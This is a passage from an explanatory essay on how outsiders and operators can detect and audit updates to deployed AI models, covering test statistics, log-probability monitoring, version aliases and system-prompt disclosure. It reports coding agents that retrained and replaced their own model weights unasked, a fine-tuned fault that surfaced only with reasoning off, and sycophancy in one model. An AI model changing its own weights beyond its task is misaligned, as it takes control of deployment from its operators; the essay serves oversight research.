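Rewording a question adds less to a test than asking a new one. If the 100 questions are 20 situations in five wordings each, and the wordings of a situation always succeed or fail together, the test has only 20 independent chances to find the fault and misses it 67 percent of the time. For this reason, Kaplan's test of changes in behavior, which uses six wordings per question, treats each group of six as a single unit in the statistics.

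Comparing two versions takes many more questions than finding one wrong answer. To detect a rise in the error rate from $p_1 = 1$ percent to $p_2 = 2$ percent, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and a 20 percent risk of missing a real rise, a simple comparison needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

independent questions for each version. Software can ask that many well within five hours, so a fast cycle doesn't rule out good automated tests. Human judgment is the bottleneck. During a two-week assessment by outside doctors, a model on Cursor's schedule could change 67 times.

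Small changes can also add up unnoticed. If each of 33 updates in a week raised the error rate by 0.1 percentage points, no single comparison between consecutive versions would be likely to show the increase, but the total would be 3.3 points. A developer should therefore compare each new version with a fixed reference version as well as with the previous one.

Even a large test can miss a fault if it runs the model with the wrong settings. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason in writing before it answers, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved like one trained on correct advice even when 75 percent of the examples were harmful, and a change appeared only at 90 percent. With reasoning off, the same weights produced steadily worse behavior as the harmful share grew. An operator who turned reasoning off to save money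 could therefore expose a fault that tests with reasoning on had missed. A single score averaged over all the kinds of behavior would also have missed the change, because it was concentrated in a few of them.

Kaplan studied only two small models and damaged them deliberately, so the percentages may not carry over to leading assistants. But the method fills a gap by first comparing two samples from the same model, to measure how much they differ by chance, and then reporting how large a change could have gone undetected. With a modest number of questions, the test reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points, so a 2 percent fault could be near the smallest it can detect.

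### Who can start an update

Cursor decides when to release a checkpoint, but its users supply the data used to update the weights. One user among many thousands has little influence, but a coordinated group could have more, especially on a rare subject such as a drug that few other people ask about.

Software can also start an update. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security company Irregular in September 2026, reported controlled experiments on coding agents with routine maintenance tasks. The agents sometimes retrained and replaced the open-weight model they ran on, though nobody had told them to change it. An operator can guard against this by requiring separate approval before any new weights go live.

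Fixed weights offer limited protection against unauthorized changes, because someone can change a model's behavior without changing its weights. In May 2025, for example, an unauthorized edit to Grok's system prompt changed its responses without any training.

### What a version name guarantees

A model can change while its name stays the same. Developers often offer an alias, a general name that points to whichever snapshot they currently recommend. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found that the name "deepseek-chat" had covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. Anthropic's aliases for some older models also move to newer snapshots, although its full model identifiers do not.

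A model's behavior can change substantially while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared how ChatGPT-5 behaved in long test conversations in August and October 2025. In August, harmful behaviors such as sycophancy outnumbered helpful ones such as pushback by about ten to one. In October, helpful behaviors outnumbered harmful ones by a similar ratio. Separate teams ran the two tests, but results for GPT-4o were about the same on both dates, so a difference in method probably doesn't explain the reversal.

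Outsiders can detect some unannounced changes cheaply. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to models every hour and recorded the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These vary a little even when nothing has changed, partly because a server processes several customers' requests together. The team therefore averaged each token's value over a batch of readings and compared two batches:

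$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $\bar a_i$ is the average log-probability of token $i$. A value of $S$ far above its usual level suggests that the model has changed. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. An hourly check would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

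Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses where companies serve models, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. All but three involved open-weight models, many of them run by hosting companies. They found none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints, which suggests that a company can keep a hosted model stable. When the team asked four companies about suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

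The method detects that something changed but doesn't identify what, so the cause could be new hardware. It also requires log-probabilities, which only 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on one large gateway provided. Small LoRA add-ons were much harder to detect than ordinary fine-tuning. A weight edit aimed at one drug might be even harder to detect, since it would barely affect the response to "x". *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also addresses cheap monitoring, including the trade-off between cost and both false alarms and missed changes.

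### Which instructions are public

Anthropic publishes dated versions of the system prompts for its Claude apps. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) describes turning them into a history that lets anyone compare two versions line by line. The history shows, for instance, that Anthropic changed Claude Opus 4's prompt twice without issuing a new version number. A new passage in Fable 5.1's prompt allows the model to explain the signs of overdose from an illegal drug but not to give doses.

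The published system prompt is incomplete. Fable 5.1's replies to Willison described rules for ending abusive conversations that are not in its published prompt, and attributed them to unpublished blocks for particular features. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but Anthropic's *System prompts* confirms that the company publishes only one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. Other businesses also don't have to publish the prompts they write for Claude.

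xAI keeps a public collection of Grok's prompts, still listed by the company in 2026. It hasn't always been complete either, since Willison found that a line xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 was missing from the published history. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reported in November 2025 that Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed nothing about the prompts for their leading systems. In July of that year, the Future of Life Institute had said the same of OpenAI, which has since let users copy the instructions for its programming tool Codex.

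### Checking a correction from outside

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers on 29 questions about how they disclose changes. The average score was 44 percent of the available points. OpenAI and Cohere scored highest, at about 62 percent each, and Meta scored lowest, at 22 percent. One person assigned the scores, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The table lists what an outsider needs, using their August 2026 findings for everything except prompts.

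| What an outsider needs | Who provides it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifier | All nine developers | Only five document one that customers can pin; none of the seven with chatbots names the snapshot behind its chatbot |
| Record of changes | Eight, as release notes | Only two mark changes that affect safety |
| System prompt | Anthropic and xAI, in part | Prompts for many features and products |
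| Safety tests tied to an exact version | Anthropic, in part | Proof that the tested version is the one in use |
| Terms that leave room for outside tests | Meta, DeepSeek and AI21 | Six restrict benchmarking or competing uses |

Even a long safety report can leave it unclear which version of a model its results describe (fourth row). OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers select dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", so a reader can't tell which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic named the exact snapshot for Claude Opus 4.7, but some of its figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions.

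A stronger link is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a hash, a short code calculated from the deployment's contents that changes if the contents change. An evaluator can record the hash and later ask for the identical version. Cryptography can also prove that an answer came from a particular model, but Chauvin and colleagues report that generating the proof takes several minutes for a 13-billion-weight model, too slow for a chat service.

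For Fendorol, the hospital pharmacist would first note the model's exact identifier, the date, and whatever is public about the prompt. The developer's change record should then show which version first had the new limit. If it does not, the pharmacist can still ask both the old and new versions about the limit, if the old one is still available.

The test questions should be held out, meaning the developer has never seen them and so cannot have trained the model on them. They should cover what follows from the number as well as the number itself. The pharmacist could ask for a weekly medication plan, paste in the old leaflet, and ask which of a patient's drugs might explain an abnormal liver test, each time with reasoning on and off. After every update, the pharmacist would have to rerun the same questions for comparison and add some new ones in case the old ones had entered the training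 data.

No hospital could do this by hand for a model that changes every five hours. Abraham and Bucknall propose sorting updates by their effects. A large change in abilities or refusals would require full retesting, a smaller measured drift would require new documentation, and a change to a prompt, filter or search system would require a log entry within a set time. This would work well for frequent updates if developers measured drift from a fixed reference version. Otherwise, small updates could add up to a large change without any of them crossing a threshold. Until such records exist, a pinned snapshot with corrections in its prompt or documents is easier for a hospital to check.

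Even then, developers' contracts may restrict testing. Cohere's terms prohibit using its service for benchmarking, and five other developers restrict competing uses in terms that could cover it. In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. A pharmacist checking one dose is unlikely to have trouble, but a university team comparing nine assistants every month has more reason to worry. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to protect such tests when researchers run them in good faith.
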